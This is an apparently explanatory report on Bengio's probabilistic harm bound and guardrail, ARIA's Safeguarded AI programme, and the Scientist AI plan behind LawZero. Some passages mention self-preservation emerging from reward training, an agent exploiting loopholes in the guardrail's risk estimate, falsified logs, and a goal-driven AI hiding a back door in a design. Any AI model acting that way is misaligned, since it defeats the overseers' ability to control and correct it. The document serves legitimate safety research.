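A controller changes the grid that it observes, and equipment ages, so real data are not like rolls of one die. The other theorem drops the assumption of independence. The posterior of the true hypothesis may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to collapse. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(τ* | D) ≥ δ × P(τ*) at all times.

If the true hypothesis starts with a prior of 1/3, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017.

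The paper explains the proof with a share price. Let the price be 1 divided by the posterior of the true hypothesis. Because the true hypothesis generates the data, the price cannot rise on average. By a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that the price ever reaches 20 times its starting value is therefore at most 1 in 20. If the chance were greater, an investor could profit on average by buying at the start and selling as soon as the price reached that level.

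A bound on harm follows directly. The true hypothesis's product cannot exceed the largest product in the set, and its posterior is at least δ × P(τ*), so

P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ (largest product) ÷ (δ × P(τ*)).

With equal priors and 95% confidence, the example gives a bound of 0.05 ÷ 0.017, or about 3, which is useless because a probability can never exceed 1. But the formula does show how strict the February rule has to be, since keeping the true risk below 0.1 in this example would require the operator to refuse any action with a product above about 0.0017.

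To get a tighter bound, the guardrail can ignore implausible hypotheses. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability and shortlists each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ × P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis is always on the shortlist, and the true risk of any action is never higher than the highest risk that any shortlisted hypothesis predicts.

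In the example, the fraction is 1 for the sound line, 0.33 for the worn line (0.3 out of 0.9) and 0.1 for the heat hypothesis. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.017, so all three are on the shortlist, and the guardrail reports 0.5 and rejects the settings. With α at 0.2, the heat hypothesis is excluded, and the guardrail reports 0.02 and accepts them, but the theorem then supports less than 40% confidence.

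In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio wrote that the approach requires, in the limit, unlimited computing power but not unlimited data. This is true of the shortlist, which works from the first observation, but not of the rule for independent data, which may fail until enough data have arrived.

The shortlist also offers some protection against tampering. Suppose the system learns about blackouts from an outage log. Under one hypothesis, harm means a blackout, and under another, it means a blackout recorded in the log. As long as the log is accurate, the data cannot distinguish the two, so their relative odds stay the same as in the prior. If someone falsifies the log, the data will favour the wrong hypothesis, perhaps strongly. With a small enough α, however, both are very likely to be on the shortlist until the log is first wrong. If falsifying the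 log counts as harm under the correct hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first attempt. If that attempt succeeds anyway, the guardrail may not block later ones.

### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a small problem for which a computer can calculate every posterior exactly. An agent plays a slot machine with ten arms. It can see which of ten features each arm has, but not the list of ten zeros and ones that determines which features pay. An arm's average payout is the number of its features that pay, and each pull adds random noise. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely.

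If a reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. High rewards are therefore dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. The agent gets at most 25 pulls and tends to choose arms with high expected rewards. Before each pull, a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeds a threshold C. If it removes all ten arms, the episode ends. The experiment ran 10,000 episodes for different values of C.

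| How the guardrail estimates risk | Result |
|---|---|
| From the true hidden list ("cheating") | Almost no explosions when C is small; many at C = 0.1 |
| Average over all hypotheses | No explosions when C is small; frequent ones at larger C, generally with less reward than cheating |
| Rule for independent data, although the data are dependent | Very cautious, with little reward |
| Shortlist, α near 0 | Rejects almost everything: few explosions, little reward |
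| Shortlist, α near 1 | Rarely rejects anything: frequent explosions |
| Shortlist, α in between | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions at C = 0.1, because the threshold applies to each pull separately. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. A grid operator would likewise have to set the limit for each action from the acceptable risk over the controller's whole period of use.

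The experiment also shows how small α must be for the guarantee to hold. Each hidden list has a prior of 1 in 1,024, so the theorem supports 95% confidence only if α is below about 1 in 20,000. At an α of 0.1, the theorem gives no guarantee at all. The shortlist was useful to the agent only at values of α well above those the theorem covers.

In a separate run, the agent pulled arms at random with no guardrail, and Bengio's team compared the shortlist's estimates with the true risks. The estimates erred on the safe side, by being too high, much more often than the theorem requires. But with a large α, they were usually too low for arms that had a 50% chance of exploding. Their good overall record came from the less dangerous arms, where a mistake matters less.

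The test favoured averaging over caution because the hidden list was drawn from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. This makes the average accurate by design, so about 5% of the pulls to which it assigns a 5% risk will explode. The experiment did not include a badly wrong prior, the case in which a worst-case rule should be most valuable.

### How far the bound can serve as a verifier

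With a perfect oracle, the shortlist comes close to Level 9 on the verifier scale of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which requires a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, but the shortlist's limit holds only with probability 1 − δ, and only if the set contains the truth. In a real system, a neural network would replace the oracle, and the guarantee would be exact only as computing power grows without limit, as was already roughly the case in Bengio's February plan. One author, presenting the work online, agreed that obtaining the oracle is the hard part and described the goal as a safety case that includes proofs, not a formal proof of safety.

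Small errors in the network's estimates can reverse a decision. If the exact posterior of the heat hypothesis is 0.1 but the network puts it at 0.01, the rule for independent data selects the worn-line hypothesis, and a shortlist with α at 0.016 drops the heat hypothesis. Both methods then give a risk of 0.02, so the settings pass. The result of a worst-case rule can depend entirely on one unlikely hypothesis, which a network can easily miss.

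The guardrail also has to find the most alarming plausible hypothesis while the operator waits. Bengio and his coauthors warn that approximating the shortlist is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. They also ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate. For example, a controller might learn to propose settings whose danger the network underestimates.

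A related result suggests that the shortlist may be worth using. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies a system that maximises reward while staying close to a model of how a person would act. If the model averages over every hypothesis about the person, the system can exploit far-fetched hypotheses that still have some probability. A model based on the same kind of shortlist avoids this because, with high probability, it never assigns an action a higher probability than the person really has of taking it. This supports caution in imitation and, by analogy, in guardrails, but it still assumes exact posteriors.

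A set of hypotheses that omits the true one causes a different failure. Bengio and colleagues give an example equivalent to tossing a fair coin, with a system that considers only two hypotheses, such as 70% heads and 70% tails. Chance runs of heads and tails keep pushing the posterior back and forth, so the system becomes almost certain of each wrong hypothesis infinitely often. A Bayesian system can therefore be very confident in a situation it cannot handle, where Bengio had expected it to report high uncertainty.

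An unsigned critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that the bound has no approximately correct fallback when the true hypothesis is missing from the set being considered. Bengio's paper does offer a partial fallback, since with independent data the posterior settles on whichever hypotheses come closest to predicting the observations. This does not restore the bound on harm, because a hypothesis that predicts ordinary evenings very well can still be wrong about blackouts. The critique also argues that checking whether the set contains the truth amounts to checking whether the world model is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was meant to solve.

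The second objection applies equally to the hand-written world models of Safeguarded AI. Bengio, unlike Dalrymple, can answer it by making the set of hypotheses so broad that it almost certainly contains the truth. A set that includes every computer program covers any world that a program can describe. But a broader set gives the true hypothesis a lower prior probability, so α has to be lower too. Under the prior in Bengio's February post, a program 1,000 bits long, about the length of a sentence of text, starts with a probability of around 10⁻³⁰¹, and the theorem requires an α even lower than that.

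With α this small, the shortlist would include absurd hypotheses, such as one that agrees with the truth until next Tuesday and then predicts a blackout whatever the operator does. If the extra clause adds 30 bits to the program, this hypothesis's posterior is about a billionth of the true hypothesis's, and no data from before Tuesday can reduce that ratio. The guardrail would therefore refuse every action on Tuesday. The operator could choose a larger α. The true hypothesis would probably stay on the shortlist once the data had singled it out, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

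*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explores a different way to handle cases where the true hypothesis is not among those considered. Its agents plan for the worst case over sets of probability distributions, so no single hypothesis has to be exactly right. When there is only one set to consider, they behave like ordinary Bayesian agents. The reported tests use small problems such as two-armed slot machines, which are far simpler than a power grid.

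### Open problems and later work

Bengio and colleagues published a revised version at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. It changed the limit at which the slot machine explodes but kept the theorems and the six open problems at the end. Four of the seven authors, including Bengio, listed his new nonprofit, LawZero, as an affiliation, and none listed ARIA.

| Open problem | Suggested approach |
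|---|---|
| Limiting excessive caution | A mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour |
| Estimating posteriors at a reasonable cost | Amortised inference, with help from random sampling |
| Finding the cautious hypothesis quickly | A network that samples mostly high-scoring hypotheses |
| Hypotheses about the whole world are too large to compute with | Bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong |
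| Turning a rule in ordinary language into a harm variable | A learned distribution over formal interpretations of the rule |
| Correcting for the network's errors | None |

Later papers bear on several of these problems, though none described here tests the bound itself. The most progress has been on caution. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes further optimisation risky. On the grid, a human operator would take over where the guardrail would only have blocked the controller. The paper proves that the agent's long-run average performance is at least about as good as the best mentor's. It also proves that, for any type of event with a simple description, the agent's own optimising will not cause such an event before a mentor has. This rules out many simple disasters if the mentors avoid them. The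 proofs use a prior over all possible programs, and the paper leaves versions that a computer could run to future work.

Ville's theorem is also useful in formal verification. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies it to systems whose transition probabilities are unknown. The method produces a range of values that contains the true ones with a chosen level of confidence, even if engineers check the data repeatedly and stop whenever they like. An operator could use it to measure how often a line fails without fixing the number of trials in advance. The method estimates the probabilities in a model whose structure engineers have already specified, so it fits ARIA's approach more easily than Bengio's.

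Experience with guardrails for language-model agents is less encouraging. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examined guardrails that use a model of the world to predict an action's consequences. Giving the predictions more influence over the agent did not steadily make it safer. Using the predictions to constrain the agent helped with some models and environments, but it could reduce how many tasks the agent completed and took much more computation.

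*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the scientist AI plan, also warns that if a scenario has a probability of practically zero, the probability of harm *given* that scenario is undefined, so an estimate of it may be meaningless. It proposes that the guardrail refuse such queries, especially when harm could result. LawZero's *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets the blocking threshold conservatively to leave a margin for the network's own errors. Developers need to know how large those errors can be to choose the margin.

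## Bengio's post at ARIA and the division of work, 2024 to 2025

ARIA appointed Bengio Scientific Director of Safeguarded AI in August 2024, the same month he and his co-authors published their bound on harm. Dalrymple remained Programme Director. By then ARIA had rewritten its plan for the machine-learning area so that a team could use Bengio's kind of method there, and it was looking for people to found an organisation that would do the work.

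### The appointment

ARIA gave its reasons for the appointment in *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024), dated 7 August. It considered Bengio's search for efficient, high-confidence safety guarantees closely aligned with its own plan for a gatekeeper, and pointed to the joint paper of May 2024 as a description of both. The Next Web (2024) had already reported in April that Dalrymple's plan built on an approach Bengio endorsed.

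Bengio's job was to give scientific and strategic advice to ARIA's staff and the research teams it funded. His role covered the whole programme but concentrated on the applications and machine-learning areas. ARIA did not announce a budget or staff for him, or any power to award grants. Its programme directors recommend which projects to fund, so his influence would have come through advice.

ARIA's newsletter carried the news along with two invitations, one for companies and researchers to apply for money to develop applications, and one for anyone interested in founding the machine-learning organisation to come forward. ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) gives the details of the second invitation and names Dalrymple and Bengio as the members of the programme team who would particularly support the new organisation.

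Bengio was still Scientific Director in April 2025, when ARIA planned to pay teams to prepare proposals for the machine-learning area and offered those teams meetings with both men. Teams that missed the deadline could submit a shorter proposal until 17 August, and ARIA promised the successful ones a meeting that would include the Scientific Director.

It is unclear whether Bengio still holds the post in autumn 2026. On its programme page, revised since May 2026, ARIA announces that Dalrymple has become a technical adviser and that Nora Ammann has succeeded him as Programme Director, but it announces no change to Bengio's role. The page's list of team members omits Bengio, but it also omits Ammann, so the omission is not evidence that he has left.

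### People and events in common

Few people apart from Bengio have a documented connection to both sides, and Ammann's is the closest. She coordinated the joint paper, and according to ARIA she had helped to run Safeguarded AI as a technical specialist since before it began, although she gave a different affiliation on the paper. Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who co-wrote the paper, received an ARIA grant for a project on the formal certification of AI agents. He is the only one of the paper's 17 authors to lead any of the 22 projects on ARIA's list of theory grants.

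The paper on the bound also provides an indirect link. Younesse Kaddar, one of Bengio's six co-authors, had earlier written a paper on Bayesian programming with Sam Staton of Oxford and others. Dalrymple's thesis cites that paper, and Staton holds one of the 22 grants. Agustin Martinez Suñe, who defended the joint paper against Dickson's criticism, later became ARIA's science and technology lead. This connects ARIA to the joint paper but not to Bengio's own research. None of these people is known to have left ARIA for LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in June 2025.

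All the documented events were ARIA's. Dalrymple and Bengio gave an interview to MIT Technology Review when Bengio was appointed. They also recorded a conversation with Ammann, moderated by Adam Marblestone, about the aims of the machine-learning area. ARIA hoped to hold joint workshops and exchange visits with similar organisations abroad, but it named no partner in its calls for proposals.

ARIA also brought its own research teams together about once a quarter. The mathematician John Baez described one of these meetings in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025). Researchers from the Topos Institute, run by his former student Brendan Fong, demonstrated their modelling software, CatColab. The institute now had a British branch, which ARIA largely funded. The programme uses some of Baez's mathematics, but he chose not to join it. He thought it might make AI better but might also have bad effects,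 and he was following it with "profoundly mixed emotions".

### How ARIA divided the work

By early 2025 the tooling area had four parts. Mathematicians were designing a language for world models, specifications and proofs. Software developers would build the "backend", which stores the models and checks the proofs, and designers would build the user interface. Social scientists would study how groups with different interests can agree on acceptable risks. Dalrymple had put this last task in the machine-learning area in his earlier thesis, but he moved it because he wanted several academic groups to work on it in public.

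In the grid example, the machine-learning organisation would supply AI assistants that help engineers write the world model. It would then train the controller and produce evidence that the risk of a blackout stays below the agreed limit. The backend would store the model and check the evidence, and an applications team would compare the controller with how the operator runs the grid today.

The machine-learning area was to receive the largest single award, £18 million, or about 30% of the programme's budget. ARIA offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams for the backend and the interfaces, and planned to review each team after a year before letting it continue. ARIA set aside £3.4 million for the social scientists and £5.4 million for the first phase of the applications area.

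Dalrymple had originally planned to recruit the applications teams last, but they started earlier. He writes in the revised thesis that experts had advised him to find out early what users need. A start-up called HASH, for example, interviewed more than 80 people who work in the medicine supply chain and built mathematical models of their processes. HASH could do this work without the finished tools, but a deployed product would need them.

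ARIA's calls of April and June 2025 give dates for the main handovers.

| Planned date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | The machine-learning organisation starts work |
| May 2026 | It approves the requirements for the backend and interfaces |
| July 2026 | ARIA narrows the applications to between two and four |
| September 2026 | The mathematicians deliver the full definition of the language |
| August or September 2027 | The software teams finish, and the machine-learning organisation takes over maintenance of their code |
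| End of 2027 | The applications teams deliver products or pilots, and the programme ends |

Under the tight timetable, the machine-learning organisation would have worked for about nine months before the language was complete, and would have had to approve the software requirements four months before the mathematicians finished the definition that the software was meant to implement. The applications teams would have had about four months to deliver after the software was ready. Every group would therefore have depended on drafts of the others' work. In his thesis, Dalrymple listed how each group could start with preliminary versions as a question he had not settled.

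The areas also had different rules about secrecy. The tooling teams had to publish their software under open licences, because Dalrymple hoped it would one day let rival companies and governments check each other's AI systems. Countries that distrust each other would both need to be able to inspect the program that checks the proofs. The machine-learning organisation would work in a secure facility and keep most of its methods secret, because a method that can make an AI system meet any specification can also make it meet a harmful one. The applications teams could treat their products as ordinary commercial property.

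### The four objectives of the machine-learning area

The machine-learning organisation was expected to take copies of an existing model and train each one further for a particular job, rather than train a frontier model from scratch. In its April 2025 call, ARIA described four objectives and warned applicants not to pursue them separately or one after another, because each depends on the others.

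**World modelling** means turning human knowledge into formal models. In his revised thesis, Dalrymple suggests training AI assistants to read physical quantities from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and charts, correct inconsistent data, and extract equations from scientific papers. On the grid, an assistant might find in the maintenance records that one line carries less current in summer, and suggest adding temperature to the model. An engineer would then discuss the change with the assistant, much as programmers review each other's code.

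The revised thesis accepts world models at Levels 2 to 4 on the joint paper's scale, which includes Bengio's at Level 2. However, the April call also requires that people be able to audit the model. A team that followed Bengio would have had to propose its own way for people to audit a large collection of hypotheses inside a neural network.

The next objective, **coherent reasoning**, is to draw correct conclusions from the model. Suppose a language model puts the chance that line A fails at 1% and the chance that lines A and B both fail at 2%. These answers cannot both be right, even if each sounds plausible, because the chance that both lines fail cannot exceed the chance that A fails. ARIA wanted methods that explicitly require answers to be consistent with each other.

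Calculating every answer exactly is often impossible. If each of 300 lines can be either working or broken, there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations. ARIA suggests either training a neural network to estimate the probabilities directly, which is called amortised inference, or using one to guide a conventional search algorithm towards the combinations to examine first.

If the network that guides a search makes a poor suggestion, the search takes longer and may run out of time before finding a dangerous combination, but any it does find is real. With amortised inference, by contrast, an error in the network makes the answer itself wrong, and the operator sees only that wrong number. The revised thesis places this objective at Level 6 of the verifier scale, where a method would cover every case only if it ran for ever.

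**Safety verification** uses the model and the reasoning methods to decide whether an action or plan is safe. For this, the April call presents both proof certificates and amortised inference, though the guarantee for amortised inference holds only as computing power approaches infinity. ARIA adds that the organisation might estimate a bound on the probability of violating the specification and reject any action whose bound exceeds a threshold, as in Bengio's guardrail.

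In the thesis, Dalrymple specifies more exactly what would count by listing three standards. These correspond to the top levels of the joint paper's verifier scale, except Level 10.

| Level | What the organisation could offer | In the grid example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Coherent reasoning combined with a search for the worst case | The estimate approaches the true worst-case risk with more computation, but nobody knows how close it is tonight |
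| 8 | Amortised inference with a practical bound on its error after a finite computation | The estimate comes with a margin of error that holds tonight |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the risk, with some form of proof certificate | A checker confirms that the risk is below the limit, according to the model |

The search for the worst case deals with unknowns that have no agreed probability, such as the failure rate of a new type of switch. A network has to look for the failure rate at which a blackout is most likely, rather than average over the possible rates. Even with such a search, Level 7 falls short of a strong guarantee, which begins at Level 8 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. ARIA was therefore willing to fund work that did not meet the standard its two directors had helped to set in May.

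The April call is looser still. The thesis allows an estimate that is correct only in the limit if its method includes adversarial training, meaning training on deliberately difficult cases. ARIA did not repeat this condition in the call, though it referred applicants to the thesis for technical details.

**Policy training**, the last objective, produces the controller. The controller should perform well in ordinary conditions and come with a safety guarantee for a limited period, such as the next day. The controller also needs a **backup policy**, which takes over when verification fails. The backup may perform worse but must satisfy the specification in a wider range of situations. On the grid, it might keep more power stations running than necessary, which costs money but leaves a reserve in case a line fails.

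The verifier can also help during training. In a technique called shielding, the training process skips any action that the verifier would reject, so the controller does not spend time learning about forbidden choices. But if the verifier is a neural network that makes errors, the controller may learn to exploit them. Bengio and his co-authors raised this loophole problem in August.

ARIA limited this objective mainly to harm that the AI system itself might cause. The objective would cover a controller that overloads a power line, but a storm that brings the line down would not be the main concern. The restriction makes the specification easier to write, but a grid operator needs protection against both.

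### When estimates joined proofs

In the earlier version of the thesis, Dalrymple divided the machine-learning area into world modelling, searching for proof certificates, training controllers that can be certified, and the social process for setting limits. Amortised methods appear only once, among the tools for fitting a model to measurements. They could help to build the world model, but the evidence that a controller was safe had to be a proof.

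| | Earlier thesis | Revised thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of safety | Proofs of upper limits on risk | Proofs, or estimates that become correct with more computation |
| Use of amortised inference | Fitting models to data | Also reasoning with the model and judging safety |
| Models that AI suggests from data alone | Individual models | Possibly a probability distribution over models |
| Backup controller | Part of one suggested technique | Part of the objective |

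The option was therefore new, as Dalrymple confirms in the revised thesis. He says he added an objective for AI systems that estimate conditional probabilities, and that the area now accepts more than sound bounds. The description of the programme also changed, from a promise in the earlier thesis to channel the potential of frontier AI "not only responsibly, but legibly and verifiably so" to a promise only to do so responsibly.

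Dalrymple says he still hoped a powerful AI could do the hard work of finding proofs, but he was not certain that this was feasible, so he wanted to explore an alternative in parallel. He proposed a different type of certificate, a complete record of a calculation that uses random samples. A checker would confirm that each step follows the rules and that the random numbers came from a public source the AI could not control.

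Taking the random numbers from a public source stops the AI from repeating a test until it gets a good result. Suppose that, according to the world model, a controller causes a blackout on 1 evening in 100, and that the AI must simulate 100 evenings to test it. About 37% of such tests will show no blackout, purely by luck. If the AI could choose the random numbers itself, it would need about three attempts on average to get a test with no blackout, but with numbers from a public source it gets only one attempt.

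Such a record can support a definite claim if the sample is large enough. After about 30,000 simulated evenings without a blackout, the operator could be 95% confident that the risk of a blackout under the model is below 1 in 10,000 per evening. This method works when someone can simulate the model directly and every unknown has a probability. It does not help when the samples come from a neural network that has only approximately learned the right distribution, because the checker can confirm that the network produced the samples but not that it learned the distribution correctly.

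The tooling area does not seem to have adapted to this change. In February 2025, ARIA listed the kinds of argument that the backend should be able to check. They include proofs in Lean 4, a programming language for computer-checked mathematics, and barrier certificates, which show that a system starting in a safe state will stay out of dangerous ones. ARIA allowed for new proof systems from its mathematicians but did not list records of random calculations. A machine-learning team that chose estimates over proofs would have had to persuade the tooling teams to add support for estimates.

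Dalrymple probably made the change between May and August 2024. The revised thesis uses the levels from the joint paper, which appeared in May, and ARIA's August request for expressions of interest already contains the four objectives. Bengio's appointment was also in August.

It is reasonable to infer that Bengio influenced the new option, but no source credits him with it, and how much of the revised text came from him is unknown. He had promoted amortised inference since early 2023, his February post offered a guarantee of this kind, and he was in contact with Dalrymple throughout. Dalrymple attributes the revisions to public feedback and to discussions with experts, whom he does not name. The joint paper, which had 17 authors, had already accepted guarantees that hold only in the limit. Dalrymple also knew the method before the appointment, since his earlier thesis mentions it.

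The effect on applicants is clearer. Under the earlier thesis, a team that wanted to estimate risks with a neural network could have worked on world models but not on verification. From August 2024, the same team could have proposed using its method to judge whether a controller was safe. Bengio's plan and ARIA's had become alternatives within the same area of the programme.

### The organisation ARIA wanted to fund

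ARIA's request of August 2024 called for a single nonprofit in the UK. A later version, ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, set the grant at £18 million and called only for a single organisation, not specifically a nonprofit. By April 2025 ARIA had restored the nonprofit requirement and decided to run the competition in two phases.

In the first phase, ARIA would spend up to £1 million on as many as five teams. Each would employ the equivalent of one or two people full time for three and a half months to write a detailed plan. Each could meet Dalrymple and Bengio at least twice, for about 90 minutes at a time. In the second phase, ARIA would award the £18 million to one organisation for work in 2026 and 2027. Teams not funded in the first phase could still apply.

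ARIA excluded for-profit companies and did not let universities host the work directly, because it did not expect either to meet its standards of governance and security. Both could still take part by setting up or joining a separate nonprofit with its own board. An AI company could, for example, contribute its brand, staff or money, as long as its own board did not control the nonprofit. Most of the work and spending had to take place in the UK, and foreign applicants had to be willing to move there.

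The winner also needed at least £3.6 million from other sources, or 20% of ARIA's grant. Applicants had to show evidence of these commitments, which could be conditional on ARIA's award. ARIA wanted the organisation to outlast the programme and become independent of its first funder. With the minimum outside contribution, the organisation would have had £21.6 million over two years for research, computing, security and administration.

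ARIA's application rules show how much it worried about misuse. In its June 2025 call, it allowed applicants up to 10 pages for the technical plan and up to 40 to describe the organisation. They had to explain how the board would work, how the organisation would keep its nonprofit character, and how it would stop its inventions from passing to a company with different aims. They also had to say how they would pay for enough computing power without giving an investor too much influence. For security, ARIA referred them to a report by RAND, an American research institute, on preventing the theft of AI models.

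The technical questions, which were shorter, required applicants to choose a measure of progress for each of the four objectives and test existing tools against it. Applicants then had to forecast how the results would improve over two years, both through their own work and through general progress in AI. An applicant who expected ordinary AI models to improve quickly would therefore have had to explain what a specialised organisation could add. ARIA admitted that it did not know which methods would work best, and it encouraged applicants to propose many and drop most of them later.

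Both versions of the thesis list as an unsolved problem whether the programme could attract strong enough people to the UK for this area. The organisation needed machine learning experts who would accept strict secrecy and nonprofit salaries, and managers who could build a secure institution within months. In April, ARIA warned that it would set a high bar and might fund no one.

The deadline for full applications was 1 October 2025. ARIA planned to interview a shortlist in November and tell applicants its final decision by December. In June it wrote that it had funded "a handful of teams" to prepare proposals. Its archive of funded projects lists the leaders of all 22 theory projects, but for the machine-learning area it lists only the maximum number of teams, five.

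LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, was founded while the competition was open, but ARIA has not named it as an applicant. If it had applied, ARIA's rules would have barred Bengio from helping to judge its proposal, because reviewers had to withdraw from decisions in which they had a real or apparent conflict of interest.

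## The scientist AI plan and the founding of LawZero, 2025

In February 2025, two months before ARIA invited teams to compete for its machine-learning grant, Bengio and 12 co-authors published the fullest account so far of his own plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that companies may lose control of the AI agents they are building, and proposes Scientist AI as a safer alternative. Twelve of the 13 authors were at Mila. Bengio was then Scientific Director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, but the paper does not list ARIA among his affiliations. In June he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to carry out the plan.

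### Intelligence without goals

The paper traces the danger to the two usual ways of training AI. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, and people sometimes lie and usually protect themselves. Developers then reward the answers they like, which teaches the model to do whatever earns the reward. Either method may give the system goals that nobody chose. The paper's main concern is self-preservation, because it helps with almost any other goal. A grid controller rewarded for low costs, for example, earns nothing once the operator has switched it off.

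The scientist AI plan divides agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. **Affordances** are the actions open to a system, such as sending commands to power stations. **Goal-directedness** means preferring one outcome to another. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, whereas a network that learns only to estimate how often power lines trip has no preference about whether they do.

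According to the paper, the catastrophes it describes require intelligence, goals and affordances, so removing any one of these would prevent most of them. It proposes keeping the intelligence, removing the goals, and limiting the affordances to reporting probabilities.

### The world model and the inference machine

Scientist AI has two components, a world model and an inference machine. The world model is a neural network that generates theories. Each theory consists of statements, in ordinary or formal language, about what causes what, such as "hot weather lowers the capacity of line A". As in Bengio's earlier posts, simple theories start with a higher probability, and theories that predict the data well become more probable relative to the others. The inference machine is another neural network that takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is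 correct, averaged over the theories.

Developers would also use the world model to train the inference machine. They would sample a theory, generate imaginary cases in which it is true, and use them as training examples. These could include a storm worse than any on record. The paper compares this with AlphaGo, which became better than any human at Go because it could practise on games generated from the rules. It concludes that only computing power limits how accurate the inference machine can become. This is true of how closely the machine follows the world model, but if no theory includes the effect of heat on line A, the imaginary storms will leave it out too.

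The two networks depend on each other in a way that could cause the system to miss a danger. Judging a theory requires an estimate of how probable the theory makes the data, and for complicated theories the world model has to rely on the inference machine for this estimate. The estimate tends to be too low for theories that take a lot of computation to apply. The paper presents this as an advantage, because it leads the system to use chemistry for large molecules, where the equations of quantum physics would be impractical. But it may be a weakness when estimating risk. Suppose large blackouts happen when a fault spreads through hundreds of power lines. A correct theory of this process would take a lot of computation, and the system might favour a theory that takes less and is right about ordinary evenings but wrong about blackouts.

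Scientist AI would also differ from an ordinary language model by looking for the causes of a text rather than imitating it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the lines on a grid are worn, and that inspectors report 99% of the sound lines as sound, but also half of the worn ones. A model that imitates the reports will call a line sound 89% of the time. Scientist AI would consider why an inspector wrote each report. The line might be sound, or it might be worn and the inspector was in a hurry. With these figures, a line reported as sound still has an 11% chance of being worn.

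The paper predicts that the network will discover such causes by itself, because a preference for simple theories should help it separate "someone wrote X" from "X is true". But estimating how often inspectors are wrong requires evidence independent of their reports, such as records of which lines later failed. By April 2026, Bengio's plan included a source of such evidence, according to a summary of his interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Developers would label mathematical proofs, program outputs and scientific measurements as facts, and other text as things that people have said.

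### Science, guardrails and safer AI research

Scientist AI has three proposed uses. One is to speed up research by proposing experiments that people would then carry out. For example, an operator may think it equally likely that line A is sound or that heat reduces its capacity. A measurement on a cold morning would be useless, because both theories predict the same result. On a hot afternoon, a warning reading might be 90% likely if the heat theory is true and 10% likely if line A is sound. Either result would then make one of the theories 90% likely.

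The value of an experiment is how much it reduces uncertainty on average. To estimate this, the system picks a possible experiment, samples a theory and then samples a result that the theory predicts. After many such trials, one network can estimate the value of a new experiment directly, and another learns to propose valuable ones. The most informative test of a power line might be to overload it, so under the plan a guardrail would check the proposals.

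Scientist AI could be that guardrail, and it could also check the actions of ordinary AI agents. The plan requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since a more capable agent might find actions whose danger the guardrail misses. This makes the plan expensive, because a guardrail for the most capable agents would need roughly the abilities of the most capable AI.

The remaining use is research on superintelligent AI, meaning AI more capable than people. Scientist AI would help researchers find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build it. An AI agent with goals of its own could give them a design with a hidden back door. The authors think a safe superintelligent agent might be necessary to defend against a hostile one. Bengio had the same reason in 2023 for seeking a way to make AI agents safe.

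Nobody knows how soon dangerous agents will appear, so the paper proposes working on two versions in parallel. For the short term, developers would take an existing language model and train it further to produce short explanations and estimate the risk of harm. For the long term, they would train a Scientist AI from scratch. Only the second version fully avoids the danger that motivates the paper, because the first is built on a model that has learned to imitate people. According to the summary of the Wiblin interview, further training of an existing model also loses the mathematical guarantees. The argument for safety is therefore weaker for the version LawZero could deliver sooner.

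### What remained of the joint framework

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites the joint paper of May 2024 twice, once as an earlier proposal to obtain safety guarantees from an explicit model of the world, and once for the idea that a simpler AI, guaranteed to stay within narrow bounds, could take over when the guardrail rejects an action. It also keeps the threshold on the probability of harm, but its specification and proof are much weaker than the joint paper's.

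| | Joint paper, May 2024 | Scientist AI plan, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Ranges from learned models to ones that experts have fully audited | Learned theories, which people can question but need not audit |
| Safety specification | Ranges from rules in ordinary language to formal logic | Rules in ordinary language, with many possible interpretations |
| Verifier | Strong guarantees need a measure of what remains unchecked, or a sound upper limit on risk | An estimate that becomes exact with unlimited computing power |
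| After a rejection | A backup controller | Block the action, or switch to a simpler AI |

The paper proposes explanations instead of an audit. A user could ask why the predictor expects a blackout, then ask for the reasons behind any step of the answer, in as much depth as they like. This is more than Bengio's earlier plans provided. But the paper concedes that the inference machine's direct answers will usually remain impossible to interpret, much as a physicist can judge how water will flow without being able to explain how they reached that judgement. Even a good explanation covers only the theories that the system considered.

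The safety specification changes the most. Scientist AI would read a rule in ordinary language and consider every plausible meaning. This avoids having to define harm formally, but someone still has to decide how to combine the meanings. For example, if the rule is "do not endanger the public" and the controller proposes cutting off a village's power for an hour to protect the rest of the grid, some meanings might allow the proposal and others might forbid it.

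| Meaning of the rule | Probability that this is the right meaning | Probability that the action breaks the rule |
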